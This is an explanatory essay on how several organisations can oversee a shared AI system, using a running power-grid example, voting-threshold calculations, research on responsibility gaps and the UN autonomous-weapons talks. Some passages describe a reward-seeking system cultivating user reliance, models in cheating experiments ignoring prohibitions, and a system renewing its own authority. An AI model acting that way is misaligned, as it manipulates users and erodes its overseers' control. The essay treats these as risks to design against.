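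**Advice or action.** If the system only gives advice, the members can refuse it. Refusing takes time, and they need to know beforehand which adviser to follow when two disagree. The Tupolev's crew had to work that out during an emergency. TCAS gives advice because the pilots still fly the aircraft, but they are required to follow it, so the advice is almost equivalent to action.

Advice can also turn into control through habit. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, models this with an equation for ε, the share of a person's behaviour that follows the system's advice:

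ε(next) = (1 − δ) × ε + η × (1 − ε)

η is the rate at which advice builds reliance, and δ is the rate at which reliance fades. If η is 0.1 and δ is zero, a person who starts out independent follows the advice 57 per cent of the time after eight rounds. The remaining 43 per cent is the same figure as in the delegation example, although this person never formally delegated anything. If δ is 0.05, reliance eventually levels off at two thirds.

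A system that earns a reward whenever its user approves may benefit from building this reliance. In one of Oberman's examples, such a system does best by giving straight answers in sessions of 15 rounds, but by cultivating reliance in sessions of 16. The exact threshold depends on the numbers he chose. His model leaves out people who use advice to form their own plan, as a careful committee would, so it probably exaggerates the danger for them.

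**Limits on spending and scope.** A limit reduces the damage even if the group has misjudged the system. In Oberman's model, an external cap on the system's influence limits how much control a person can lose, but does not restore control already lost. The limit has to cover the total as well as each decision, because a system that may cut 50 megawatt-hours at a time without approval can cut 2,000 in forty steps. However, the system is most likely to reach its limit during an unusual storm, when the members may be hardest to contact.

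Enforcing limits outside the AI model is better than relying on instructions, because explicit prohibitions did not always stop the models in the cheating experiments. A payment system that rejects any transfer above a set amount works even if the AI does not follow its instructions.

Setting an end date on the system's authority changes what happens if the members disagree. Suppose the group needs four votes out of five both to grant authority and to take it back. Without an end date, any two members who benefit from a delegation can keep it in place. With an end date, renewal takes four votes, so any two members who object can block it and the authority ends on that date.

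End dates are of little use if the group renews everything automatically. Suppose the electricity group still hands over 10 per cent of its remaining decisions every quarter, but each delegation now lasts one year. If the members never renew a delegation, they make about 69 per cent of the decisions in the long run. If they renew 80 per cent of delegations each time, their share falls to 31 per cent, and at 95 per cent it falls to 10 per cent. The group should therefore record how often it renews delegations and what evidence it considered.

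**Who may renew.** The obvious choice is the members who granted the authority, voting under the same rule. Because a vote takes time, the group might let its chair extend a delegation once for 30 days during an emergency. The group should not give this power to Member 7 alone if Member 7's engineers earn money from running the system. If the system could renew its own authority, the end date would not limit how long it kept that authority.

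Aviation has long experience with a narrow task and a firm rule on when to obey the system, and Köbis and colleagues tested written prohibitions in the laboratory. Legislatures have long put end dates on emergency powers. There seem to be no comparable trials of end dates and caps on AI systems that several organisations share. Oberman also finds that wiping a system's memory often enough removes its incentive to build reliance, but this is a mathematical result, and a reset would delete what the system had learned about the grid.

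### Keeping the ability to take a decision back

The right to end a delegation is of little use if nobody can still do the work. If the delegation expires in January and no one can forecast demand, the members will probably renew it whatever they think of the system. Setting the end date in summer and testing the human forecasters before the vote would be better.

People who stop doing a task also become less able to check it. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, an opinion piece, gives the example of a lawyer who, after two years of reviewing AI-drafted contracts without writing any, may be less able to notice what a contract leaves out. It also cites flight-simulator studies in which pilots made errors in about 55 per cent of cases where the automation was wrong, although the information they needed was available. Those pilots could still fly, so the figure shows misplaced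 trust rather than lost skill. The article gives no data on how quickly skill declines.

A group can also lose its skills when people leave, even if nobody forgets anything. If a quarter of the remaining forecasters leave each year and nobody trains replacements, 24 per cent are left after five years (0.75⁵). Kulveit and colleagues warn that this loss can begin before the system is ready, because employers and workers have less reason to invest in skills they expect AI to replace.

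A human backup can also be assigned but unavailable, as Zurich's second controller was while he rested. According to Code7700, his colleague was working at two screens with the telephones out of order, and did not know that warning systems were offline. The Boeing's crew regularly practised whole flights in a simulator, while the Tupolev's crew had taken courses on TCAS but had never done such exercises. The investigators do not list this difference in training among the immediate causes, but it is a reason to rehearse the handover as well as teach people the rules.

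Maintaining a real backup takes money and time, and the amount depends on the task. Suppose the electricity group holds its practice day every month instead of once each winter, with two forecasters working a full day and the five members half a day each. This takes 54 working days a year, about a quarter of one full-time job. If the group also uses the human decisions on those days, it gives up the system's advantage on 12 days a year, or about 3 per cent of the time. It can avoid that loss by letting the system run while the humans practise alongside it, but people may take less care when they know their decisions will not count. A mixture is probably best, with most sessions run in parallel and a few in which the humans decide, at first in mild weather.

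These sessions also provide measurements that the general literature lacks. Suppose the human forecasts were off by 4 per cent when the group first delegated the task and by 9 per cent two years later. The members would know that the delegation had become harder to reverse, and could pay for more training before voting on whether to renew it.

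## Setting how many must agree, and who answers for the result

A group that has kept its forecasters in practice can take a decision back from the system if enough members agree. The number who must agree affects how often the group misses an emergency, how often it stops the system for no reason, and whether anyone answers for the result.

### Missed emergencies and false stops

Suppose the electricity system starts cutting off homes with medical equipment, and the members have to notice this and vote to stop it. Each of the five recognises a real emergency with probability 0.7 and, when nothing is wrong, raises a false alarm with probability 0.05. If they judge independently, at least one of them notices a real emergency with probability 1 − 0.3⁵, or 99.8 per cent. For higher thresholds, the chance of getting exactly j votes is

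C(5, j) × pʲ × (1 − p)⁵⁻ʲ

and the chance of at least k votes is the sum of these terms from j = k to 5. C(5, j) is the number of ways to choose j members out of five, and p is 0.7 in an emergency and 0.05 otherwise. The last two columns of the table assume that the members check the system 1,000 times and that 10 of these checks fall in an emergency.

| Votes needed to stop | Emergencies caught | False stops when nothing is wrong | Emergencies missed in 1,000 checks | False stops in 1,000 checks |
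|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of five | 99.8% | 22.6% | 0.02 | 224 |
| Two of five | 96.9% | 2.3% | 0.3 | 22 |
| Three of five | 83.7% | 0.12% | 1.6 | 1 |
| Four of five | 52.8% | 0.003% | 4.7 | 0.03 |
| All five | 16.8% | Almost none | 8.3 | Almost none |

Unanimity is a poor rule for stopping, since it misses five emergencies out of six. The choice between the lower thresholds depends on how bad a missed emergency is compared with a false stop. Going from three votes to two catches 1.3 more emergencies in 1,000 checks and causes 21 more false stops, so it is worthwhile if a missed emergency is more than 16 times as bad as a false stop. Going from two votes to one is worthwhile only if a missed emergency is about 700 times as bad. The real threshold may be even higher, because people who see 224 false stops for every 10 real ones may begin to ignore all stops.

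These rates hold only if the members judge independently. If all five rely on one briefing written by the system, they all see the emergency or all miss it, and every rule in the table catches 70 per cent of emergencies with 5 per cent false stops. If they rely on such a briefing half the time and judge independently the other half, the two-vote rule catches 83.5 per cent, with 3.6 per cent false stops. A later section covers ways to keep members' judgements independent of the system's advice.

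### Why starting, continuing and stopping differ

Starting a system by mistake can do lasting damage, while delaying it by mistake usually wastes only time, so it makes sense to require many of the parties to agree before it starts. Fewer should usually have to agree to stop it, because failing to stop it in time can be more harmful than stopping it unnecessarily. This assumes the system can stop safely, which may not be true of one that keeps a hospital supplied.

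A system's authority needs a vote to continue only if it has an end date. Renewal should then probably require at least as many votes as the initial approval. Otherwise, a system that needed four votes to start its trial could continue with three after losing one supporter because of its performance.

The thresholds for starting and stopping the system also affect each other. If any two of the five members can stop the system whenever they like, it runs only while at least four are willing to let it run, even if the rules let three start it. A low threshold for stopping can give a small minority a permanent veto. The group can avoid this by, for example, letting two members stop the system for 48 hours and requiring three to keep it off after that. As part of planning for deadlock, the group must also decide in advance what happens if the later vote fails.

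### The unilateralist's curse

Letting any one member start a project alone can be harmful even when every member means well. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group whose members all want what is best for everyone but differ in their estimates of how good a project is. If each can go ahead alone, the most optimistic member decides for all of them, and the most optimistic estimate is likely to be too high. They call this the *unilateralist's curse*. One of their examples is Thomas Austin, who released European rabbits in Australia in 1859, expecting little harm. Many people could have done so before him. The rabbits later destroyed large areas of farmland.

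In their model, each member's estimate is the project's true value plus a random error, which follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. If the true value is −1, each member has a 16 per cent chance of wrongly thinking the project worthwhile. With five members who can each act alone, the chance that somebody goes ahead is 1 − 0.84⁵, or about 58 per cent. The same model shows how other thresholds would perform, for a bad project worth −1 and a good one worth +1:

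| Votes needed to start | Bad project goes ahead | Good project goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| One of five | 58% | Almost always |
| Two of five | 18% | 99.7% |
| Three of five | 3.1% | 96.9% |
| Four of five | 0.3% | 82% |
| All five | 0.01% | 42% |

The bottom row shows the opposite problem. When everyone must agree, the most pessimistic member decides, and the group abandons most of its good projects. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the same curse in reverse, and give the vetoes of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council as an example. They find that a majority vote does well in their model, where good and bad projects matter equally. A group that worries more about starting a bad project than missing a good one might require four votes. This cuts bad starts to about a tenth of the rate under majority rule, but loses 18 per cent of the good projects.

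Members can also correct for the curse on their own by acting only when their estimate is well above zero. In one version of the model, the best cut-off is 0.54 when two people could act and 1 when four could. *Rational Unilateralists Aren’t So Cursed*, a post on LessWrong, argues that being able to act alone is not enough to make people subject to the curse. Members who know how many others could act and allow for it avoid most of the damage. But this works only if every member does it, and someone determined to start the system is unlikely to.

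One objection to requiring agreement is that people acting alone have sometimes done good. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which showed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most colleagues with the same access would presumably have voted against it. Bostrom and colleagues concede that acting alone may have done more good than harm overall, but reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past societies may have been too obedient for other reasons. The forum post *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* uses their concession against them. For an oversight group, Ellsberg's case is a better argument for letting any member voice concerns publicly than for letting any member start the system.

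A vote also fails if someone can ignore it. Bostrom and colleagues imagine five countries voting on whether to cool the climate. They doubt that one of the five should have a vote, because it will go ahead whatever the result. Member 1 could also ignore a vote, because it runs the electricity group's data centre. The other members could let it vote only if it accepts a lock that it can't open alone.

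### Two-person rules in practice

The American military applies a threshold of two to launching nuclear missiles. Naumov and Tao (2025), in *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making*, describe the procedure for the Minuteman II. After the President orders a launch, two officers must turn their keys at the same moment, and the keys are 12 feet apart, so one person can't turn both. A crew at another site must turn another pair of keys before the missiles launch. The distance enforces the threshold physically, which a written rule can't do. But the officers all act on the same order, so the extra keys protect against a rogue officer much better than against a mistaken President.

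Article 14(5) of the European Union's AI Act bars an organisation from acting on a match from remote biometric identification until at least two people have confirmed it. These systems identify people without their involvement, for example by comparing a face on CCTV with a database. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the people checking the match must have the necessary competence, training and authority, and must each verify and confirm it separately.

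The requirement covers fewer systems than it may seem to. The European Commission gives the example of a camera that checks people at a stadium entrance against a list of banned visitors, which is not remote because people have to step in front of it to get in. The requirement also excludes systems that only confirm that people are who they claim to be. EU or national lawmakers can waive the second check in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate, although a wrong match there could lead to someone losing their freedom. According to *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a summary by the law firm Orrick, an amendment in July postponed the start of the requirement from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. There is therefore no experience yet of how well it works.

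The word "separately" matters because independent checks reduce the chance that both people confirm a false match. If each checker wrongly confirms one false match in ten, two independent checkers will both confirm one in a hundred. If the second simply follows the first, both will still confirm one in ten. The article doesn't require the two checkers to work for different organisations, but an oversight group could add that condition to its own rules.

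### When nobody answers for the outcome

Thresholds make mistakes rarer but don't close the responsibility gap that voting can leave. Naumov and Tao study such gaps with decision trees, in which each branching point is a decision by one or more people and each path ends in yes or no. A person has a *strategy* for an outcome if they can guarantee it whatever the others do. They are *responsible* for the actual outcome if, at some point along the path taken, they had a strategy for the opposite one.

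Suppose the electricity system starts only if Member 3 and then Member 7 approve:

```
Member 3
├── refuses ──> system stays off
└── approves ──> Member 7
                 ├── refuses ──> system stays off
                 └── approves ──> system starts
```

If the system starts, both members are responsible, because either could have refused. If Member 3 approves and Member 7 refuses, only Member 7 is responsible for leaving it off. If Member 3 refuses, nobody is responsible for leaving it off, because Member 3 couldn't have guaranteed a start, since Member 7 might have refused, and Member 7 never got to decide.

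Member 7 is a *dictator* at its own branching point, which in this theory means only that it can guarantee either outcome from there. A procedure is an *elected dictatorship* if every path passes through a point where somebody is a dictator. The tree above fails this test, because the path on which Member 3 refuses has no such point. The following one passes:

```
Member 3
├── picks Member 5 ──> Member 5 starts the system or leaves it off
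└── picks Member 7 ──> Member 7 starts the system or leaves it off
```

Member 3 can't guarantee either outcome, but whoever Member 3 picks can guarantee both and is responsible for the result. This doesn't require a formal election. Naumov and Tao give the example of a dean who may decide a question or pass it to a committee. The dean is responsible even for the committee's decision, because he could have made a different one himself. By the same reasoning, a chair who could decide alone but lets an AI system do it is still responsible for what the system decides.

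Naumov and Tao prove that a yes-or-no procedure in which everyone knows the earlier moves has no responsibility gap if and only if it is an elected dictatorship. In an elected dictatorship, a dictator on the path could always have guaranteed the opposite outcome, and so is responsible. The proof of the other direction looks at the first point on a path where anyone can guarantee an outcome. If Member 1 can guarantee "off" there but not "on", nobody else can guarantee "on" either, because Member 1 could prevent it. The decision can then continue to "off" without anyone gaining the power to guarantee "on", so nobody is responsible. If the procedure has no gap, Member 1 must therefore be able to guarantee both outcomes at that point, which makes Member 1 a dictator.

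The theorem also covers simultaneous votes. In a secret ballot that needs three votes out of five, no member can guarantee either outcome, so nobody is ever responsible, even for a three-to-two result. If the members instead vote aloud in turn, someone is responsible in 12 of the 32 possible sequences of votes, those in which the first four members split evenly.

A responsibility gap is most troubling when several people must agree to prevent harm. *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) discusses American states where a prisoner on death row gets clemency only if both a board and the governor support it. If the board refuses and the prisoner turns out to be innocent, neither is responsible on this definition, because the board couldn't have guaranteed clemency and the governor couldn't overrule the board. The gap remains if the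 governor decides first. A rule that needs three of five votes to stop an AI system has the same defect.

The theorem fails once there is a third option. Suppose the system can be off, at half capacity or at full capacity, and Member 5 rules out one option before Member 7 chooses between the other two. Member 5 could have ruled out whichever option Member 7 chose, so Member 5 is responsible for every outcome, even though nobody is a dictator.

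Responsibility is also harder to assign when people lack information. If Bob draws a straw without knowing which is short, he has a winning move but can't know which it is. Naumov and Tao therefore hold people responsible in such cases only if they knew how to bring about the other outcome. Under this definition, a dictator who knows what to do on every path still prevents gaps in responsibility, but so do some other procedures.

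### When several people answer at once

*Diffusion of responsibility* is the opposite condition, in which more than one person is responsible for the same outcome. If the US Congress passes a bill, the President vetoes it and Congress fails to override the veto, each could have made the bill law and each can blame the other. Naumov and Tao (2025) prove in *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making* that when people decide in turn and know the earlier moves, only an elected dictatorship can avoid diffusion. With two people, one must be a dictator from the start. A secret majority ballot avoids diffusion without a dictator, but only because nobody is responsible for the result.

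Spreading responsibility over more people can do harm. If any of the five members can stop the electricity system, each may wait for someone else to do it. Suppose each member who recognises an emergency leaves it to the others half the time. Under the one-vote rule, the members then stop the system in 88 per cent of emergencies (1 − 0.65⁵) instead of 99.8 per cent.

The order of decisions can help settle who is responsible for a failure. In an example from Jiang and Naumov, Ann, Bob and Charles each choose a red, white or blue costume for a dance competition, and the judges disqualify the team unless a man and a woman wear the same colour. If all three choose at once, nobody can guarantee success. If Ann chooses last, she can always match one of the men, so she alone is responsible for a failure. If she chooses first, either man can match her, so both men are responsible. A group can apply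 this by having the member who can correct everyone else's mistakes act last.

### Peer oversight

Some groups may want several people to be responsible for every harm, so that each can catch the others' mistakes. Mohsen and Naumov (2026), in *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making*, call this *peer k-oversight*. A procedure has it if, whenever harm occurs, at least k participants at some point had a strategy to prevent it.

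They explain the idea with three factories and three lakes. Each factory must empty a tank of pollutant into one of two lakes: F1 into A or B, F2 into B or C, and F3 into C or A. If two tanks go into the same lake, its fish die. The factories act in turn and see the earlier choices. If F1 chooses A and F2 chooses B, F3 can save all the fish by choosing C, so it is responsible if it chooses A. If F1 chooses A and F2 chooses C, fish die whatever F3 does. No factory could have guaranteed their survival at any point, so there is a responsibility gap. Putting F2 and F3 under one company closes the gap, because that company can save all the fish whatever F1 chooses.

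In a larger version, three more factories with the same choices act after the first three, and fish die only if four tanks go into one lake. One AI agent running all six factories could always prevent this, but nobody could correct its mistakes. If one agent runs the first three factories and another runs the last three, either can put one tank into each lake, and the other can add at most two to any lake. Each agent can therefore guarantee on its own that the fish survive, so both are responsible if the fish die, which is two-oversight. Splitting the factories equally among three agents also gives two-oversight but needs an extra agent.

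Mohsen and Naumov prove that this holds generally. If any way of distributing the decisions achieves k-oversight, then some distribution among just k agents does too, and a computer can find it efficiently. In their proof, each stage of the process has a safety level, with harm at level zero. A single step can lower the level by at most one, and at every stage some step keeps it from falling. If the process starts at level k or higher, the designer can put one agent in charge of each level from 1 to k. Harm can then occur only if every agent lets the process fall below the level it controls.

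The conclusion about dictators doesn't apply to peer oversight, because peer oversight concerns only harmful outcomes. In the tree where Members 3 and 7 must both approve a start, both are responsible if starting is the harm, but there is a responsibility gap if leaving the system off is the harm. The members therefore need to agree on what counts as harm, and a manufacturers' federation and a consumers' association may disagree about that.

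The model also leaves out how likely people are to use their power. If two overseers each miss an impending harm 30 per cent of the time, both will miss it 9 per cent of the time when they judge independently, but 30 per cent of the time when they rely on the same briefing. Two copies of one AI model would count as two agents, although they might make the same mistakes. Mohsen and Naumov treat all harms as equally serious, and suggest that future work could require more overseers for worse ones. They also assume that a designer can give any decision to any agent. But in the electricity group, Member 3 can't take over the forecast if only Member 7 employs engineers.

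### Whether "could have prevented it" is the right test

Both lines of research rely on the principle that people are morally responsible for what they did only if they could have done otherwise, which the philosopher Harry Frankfurt stated in 1969. As Mohsen and Naumov note, Frankfurt himself constructed cases in which the principle fails. A similar case could arise in the electricity group if Member 9 freely decided to keep a dangerous system running, unaware that Member 7's engineers would have blocked any attempt to stop it. Member 9 couldn't have prevented the harm but would still seem to share the blame.

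The test can also blame the wrong person. Jiang and Naumov describe a driver who brakes at a yellow light and is hit by a lorry too heavy to stop in time. By their definition, the driver in front is responsible because he could have avoided the collision by driving on, and the lorry driver is not. Most people would ask why the lorry was so close, but the model starts too late to include the lorry driver's decision to follow at that distance. An oversight group that uses such a tree should therefore begin it well before the emergency.

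For committees, the larger problem is that too many people escape blame under this test. Mohsen and Naumov imagine three people who vote unanimously, by secret ballot, to kill a cat. None of them could have saved it alone, yet most of us would blame all three. All three are to blame under a test based on *best effort*, because each could have voted to spare the cat and didn't. Under another test, blame falls on whoever took the step that made the harm unavoidable. That is F2 in the factory example and the board in the clemency case, but nobody in the ballot.

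The best-effort test is fairer for judging how members voted, and it gives each of them a reason to vote carefully even when the result looks certain. The test of ability to prevent harm is more useful for designing the rules, because it identifies who has the power to act before anything goes wrong. A group can use both by recording every vote with its reasons and giving a named person enough power to answer for the outcome.

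That person can still get help from the others. For example, one member could be on duty each week and have the final say on stopping the system, but only after reading the other four members' written judgements. If the duty member stops the system whenever at least two of the five see an emergency, the error rates are the same as under the two-vote rule, and one person answers for the result. The drawback, as with any final say, is the risk of capture.

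A safer variant lets the duty member stop the system alone and also lets any two of the others stop it. The duty member can then answer for every missed emergency, having had the power to prevent the harm, and a corrupt duty member can't keep the system running if two colleagues vote to stop it. With the error rates used above, this variant catches 97.5 per cent of emergencies and causes false stops in 6.3 per cent of checks when nothing is wrong. The plain two-vote rule catches nearly as many emergencies with 2.3 per cent false stops, so having someone answer for every missed emergency almost triples the rate of false stops.

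## Planning for disagreement

Even with a well-chosen threshold, a group will sometimes fail to agree. The system keeps acting in the meantime, and its actions stand until enough members agree to undo them. This can give the system a good deal of freedom even if it has no formal authority to make decisions.

### How division leaves the system free to act

Suppose the electricity system moves the setting to 6 overnight. The members still prefer 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, and any of them can propose a different setting. If three votes are enough, Members 1, 3 and 5 will move it back to 5, and no three members will then agree to change it again. If a change needs four votes, those three also need Member 7, who prefers 6 to 5, so the setting stays at 6.

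The system's *room for discretion* is the range of actions it can take that the group could not agree to reverse. If the n members' preferences are ordered from lowest to highest and a change takes k votes, where k is more than half of n, this range runs from the (n − k + 1)th preference to the kth. With five members and four votes needed, it runs from the second preference to the fourth. If those two preferences are 3 and 7, four members want a higher number whenever the setting is below 3, and four want a lower one whenever it is above 7.

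| What it takes to change the system's setting | Settings that stand |
|---|---|
| Three of five | 5 only |
| Four of five | 3 to 7 |
| All five | 1 to 9 |
| Three of five, but only if Member 7 allows a vote | 5 to 9 |

In the last row, the chair can refuse to hold a vote. If the system chooses 8, a vote would bring the setting back to 5. The chair, member 7, is closer to 8 than to 5, so it keeps the matter off the agenda. The system then has as much freedom to choose the setting under majority rule as it would have under a four-of-five rule.

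Political scientists have analysed this problem in government agencies, which also answer to several masters. In *Congressional Influence on Bureaucracy*, John Ferejohn and Charles Shipan (1990) model an American agency that sets a policy first. Congress can then pass a law to overrule it, and the president can veto that law. The possibility of a veto weakens Congress's influence, because an agency is harder to overrule when the president likes its policy. In *Who Controls the Bureaucracy?*, Thomas Hammond and Jack Knott (1996) argue that an agency's freedom depends on how much its masters disagree. That freedom can therefore change greatly from one year to the next, even if the agency's legal powers stay the same.

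In *Veto Players*, George Tsebelis (2002) defines a veto player as anyone who must agree before a change can be made. Under a unanimity rule, all five members of the electricity group are veto players. Adding a sixth member who preferred 4 would not widen the range of settings the system could choose without the group overturning them, because 4 already lies between the lowest and highest preferences, 1 and 9. If the five members instead preferred 4, 4.5, 5, 5.5 and 6, only settings from 4 to 6 would stand, even under unanimity.

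This matters even if the system has no aims of its own. If a faulty forecast leads it to choose 3 when it should have chosen 6, the mistake is as hard to reverse as a deliberate choice. Higher thresholds help prevent mistaken reversals of a good setting, as the error rates in the previous section suggest, but they also make a bad setting harder to change.

The calculation assumes that the members disagree about only one thing, that the system knows their preferences and that they can propose any setting they like. If they also have to decide how long each cut lasts, a majority can usually agree to change any combination of setting and duration. Any choice the system made would then be open to reversal, but so would the group's own decisions. A system that doesn't know the preferences may try a setting it can't keep. Under the four-of-five rule, it can keep the setting at 7, but if it tries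 8, Members 1, 3, 5 and 7 can agree on 6.5.

Restricting what members can propose usually helps the system, because the power to cancel its choice gives them much less control if they can't also choose the replacement. Suppose three members, whose preferred settings are 5, 7 and 9, can cancel the system's choice only by returning to an old setting of 3. All three prefer any setting between 3 and 7 to the old one, so they won't vote to cancel a choice in that range.

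### What happens if nobody decides

A group can remove the advantage of acting first by requiring approval before a setting takes effect. The old setting then stays until enough members approve a new one. This favours the default over the system's choice, so the choice of default can matter as much as the voting rule.

There are three common options for the default: the system runs until the group stops it, it halts unless the group renews it, or it drops to a reduced mode. To compare them, suppose the system is running at a setting of 6 and any decision needs four votes. Without the system, staff would allocate cuts by telephone and find it easier to disconnect streets than factories, so the result would be like a setting of 2. The reduced mode holds the setting at 5.

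| Default | Result if the members can't agree | Who gains |
|---|---|---|
| Runs until stopped | The setting stays at 6 | Members 7 and 9, and whoever is paid to run the system |
| Halts unless renewed | Manual control, equivalent to 2 | Members 1 and 3 |
| Drops to a reduced mode | The setting goes to 5 and stays there | Member 5 |

The threat of a halt can change the outcome even if the system never halts. Members 5, 7 and 9 want to renew but need a fourth vote. Member 3 prefers manual control to a setting of 6, so it can demand a setting of 3 in return for its vote, and the other three would rather accept that than return to manual control. The new default has moved the result from 6 to 3, although none of the five members' preferences have changed.

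Halting is a sensible default for a system whose absence is only inconvenient, such as one that drafts reports. But if the system balances a power grid from second to second, a sudden halt could black out a hospital. The people harmed most may have no vote, and members who gain from a halt can use the danger to win concessions from the others. Halting such a system is safe only if people are ready to take over at once, which is another reason for the practice days described earlier.

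A reduced mode is usually better for such a system. It might keep hospitals supplied, stay within fixed safety limits and accept no new tasks while staff take over street by street. But it could become permanent. In the example, no four members would agree to change the setting from 5, and a fixed setting becomes less suitable as the weather changes. The group can make this less likely by choosing a reduced mode that every member dislikes a little, such as one that charges them each for the extra staff.

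Different powers can also have different defaults. For example, the system's authority to disconnect a new class of customers could lapse unless the group renews it, while its duty to keep clinics supplied could continue in reduced mode.

### Software agents with separate owners

Organisations can also deadlock when each sends its own AI agent, a program that carries out tasks by itself, to work on something they share. For this situation, *MPAC* (Qian, Fang and Li, 2026) proposes a protocol, a set of rules for the messages the agents exchange. A company that owned all the agents could settle any conflict by giving an order. Qian and colleagues see three options for independent owners: agreeing, following a policy they adopted in advance, or turning to an arbiter they have all accepted.

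In the protocol's stricter mode, an agent must announce what it plans to do and which files or other resources it will affect before it acts. A program called the coordinator compares the plans and reports any overlap. The agents involved can accept or dispute the report, and one of them can pass an unresolved conflict to the arbiter. If no decision arrives within a time limit, the coordinator rejects any change to the contested part, while work on everything else continues.

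In the earlier example, engineers want to reconnect a factory and a housing estate to a grid that can supply only one of them. If Member 1 and Member 9 used agents that followed this protocol, the overlap would be discovered before either agent acted. If neither gave way in time, both sites would stay without power. This freeze, a kind of halt confined to one line, would prevent an overload, but it would favour anyone content with the present state and would be dangerous if the estate had a clinic.

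Owners must also decide at the start whether agents act first and report afterwards or wait for authorisation. Qian and colleagues recommend waiting when the agents belong to different organisations. Waiting removes the first-mover advantage described above.

The demonstrations show that the messages work, but they are a weak test of disagreement. In one, two agents running on Anthropic's Claude were trying to change the same two files, one to fix a security flaw and the other to remove duplicated code. When asked separately, both ranked the security fix first. In another, three agents reviewed code in 27 seconds instead of 132. That comparison was a single run in which the slower agents had to work one after another, so it doesn't show how the protocol would handle owners who want incompatible things.

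Another demonstration included a dispute the agents couldn't settle. One of them passed it to the arbiter, a third Claude agent whose decision was binding. The protocol is meant to keep human authority available at every point, but it allows the owners to make an AI the arbiter. It also assumes that the coordinator is honest. In the electricity group, Member 1 would probably host the coordinator, since it runs the data centre.

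### Ways out of deadlock

**Escalation.** A group can refer the dispute to a court, a regulator or another higher body. The main advantage is that someone with no stake can give a final answer. But members may stop compromising, because whoever loses in the group may still win before the higher body. A member can also stop the higher body from working. The United States blocked appointments to the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body until, in December 2019, too few of its members were left to hear new appeals. The electricity group should therefore name its arbiter and a substitute before a dispute arises.

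**A rotating chair** gives every member a turn at leading the group, so nobody can exploit the position for long. In the Council of the European Union, the presidency passes to another government every six months, and that government chairs most meetings and drafts compromises. If the electricity group also let the chair decide when members were deadlocked, a member could hold up agreement until its own turn came. The setting could also jump from 9 in January to 1 in February, which would make it hard for factories and households to plan.

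A fair lottery can't be bribed or lobbied, and it favours no one. In January 2018, Virginia officials drew a name from a bowl to settle a tied election. The draw also decided whether the Republicans would keep their majority in the state's House of Delegates or share the seats equally with the Democrats. But the prospect of a draw can discourage compromise. If the electricity group drew one member at random to choose the setting, the result would on average be 4 points away from what Member 1 wants. A compromise at 5 is also 4 points away, so unless Member 1 dislikes risk, it loses nothing by refusing the compromise. The same is true of Member 9. Member 5 would do much worse under the draw, with the result on average 2.4 points from what it wants instead of 0. A draw between two proposals that each have some support would do less damage.

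**A time limit** stops members from talking for ever and makes them reveal what they will accept. It also helps whoever likes the default, meaning the outcome if time runs out, since that member only has to wait. Even an unpleasant default doesn't guarantee a quick agreement. When the US Congress fails to agree on a budget in time, many federal offices close, although staff who protect life and property keep working. In autumn 2025 the closure lasted 43 days.

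**A casting vote for the system.** The system is always available, answers at once and doesn't belong to either side, so a group might give it a casting vote. In the electricity group, three members could then change the setting if the system agreed with them. Suppose the system prefers 6. Without its vote, the group can get stuck anywhere from 3 to 7. With it, the group can get stuck only between 5 and 6, because Members 5, 7 and 9 and the system would raise any setting below 5, and Members 1, 3 and 5 and the system would lower any setting above 6.

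Giving the system the casting vote removes most of the deadlock, but the options still open to it include the setting it prefers. A majority of three gets its way only when the system sides with it. Whoever trains or instructs the system in effect gains a vote, and a system that benefits from being needed has no reason to help the members agree. The closest practical example is the AI arbiter in the MPAC demonstration, where little was at stake.

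For a system that people depend on, the safest combination is probably a short time limit followed by a reduced mode, with a human arbiter if the dispute continues. Giving the system the casting vote is easier to defend for small decisions that any two members can reverse the next day.

### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

States have spent more than ten years discussing weapons that select and attack targets without human control. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 parties and decides by consensus. Any single country can therefore block an agreement, as the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) explains. Each state would control its own weapons rather than share one system, but they are trying to agree on common rules for human control. If they fail to agree, no new rules apply, which suits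 states developing such weapons.

Many countries want a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. Farge's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* reports that about 100 supported binding rules within a short time, while the United States, Russia and Israel were opposed. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) gives a lower figure, with 76 states, 70 of them parties to the convention, having expressed support for moving to negotiations by September. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants to ban autonomous weapons that have unpredictable effects or target people, and to restrict the rest.

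The UN General Assembly, by contrast, votes by majority, and its resolutions on these weapons have won overwhelming support. Two United Nations press releases report the votes, *Threat of Mass-Destruction Weapons in Space, New Technology in Military Domain* for 2024 and *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* for 2025. The 2026 figures, from The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’*, are for the October vote in the Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament and votes before the full Assembly does.

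| Year | For | Against | Abstaining | States against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 | Belarus, North Korea, Russia |
| 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 | Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |
| 2026 (committee) | 163 | 5 | 9 | Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |

Support for the resolutions hardly fell as their demands grew. The 2024 resolution expressed concern about the weapons and affirmed that international law applies to them. The 2025 text asked the convention's parties to finish the elements of an agreement with a view to future negotiations, and the 2026 text called for negotiations. China abstained in 2025 and 2026.

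The convention's expert group made some progress under the consensus rule. In early September 2026, 128 countries agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons, according to AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). Seven states (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) then proposed that the review conference in November start negotiations on rules.

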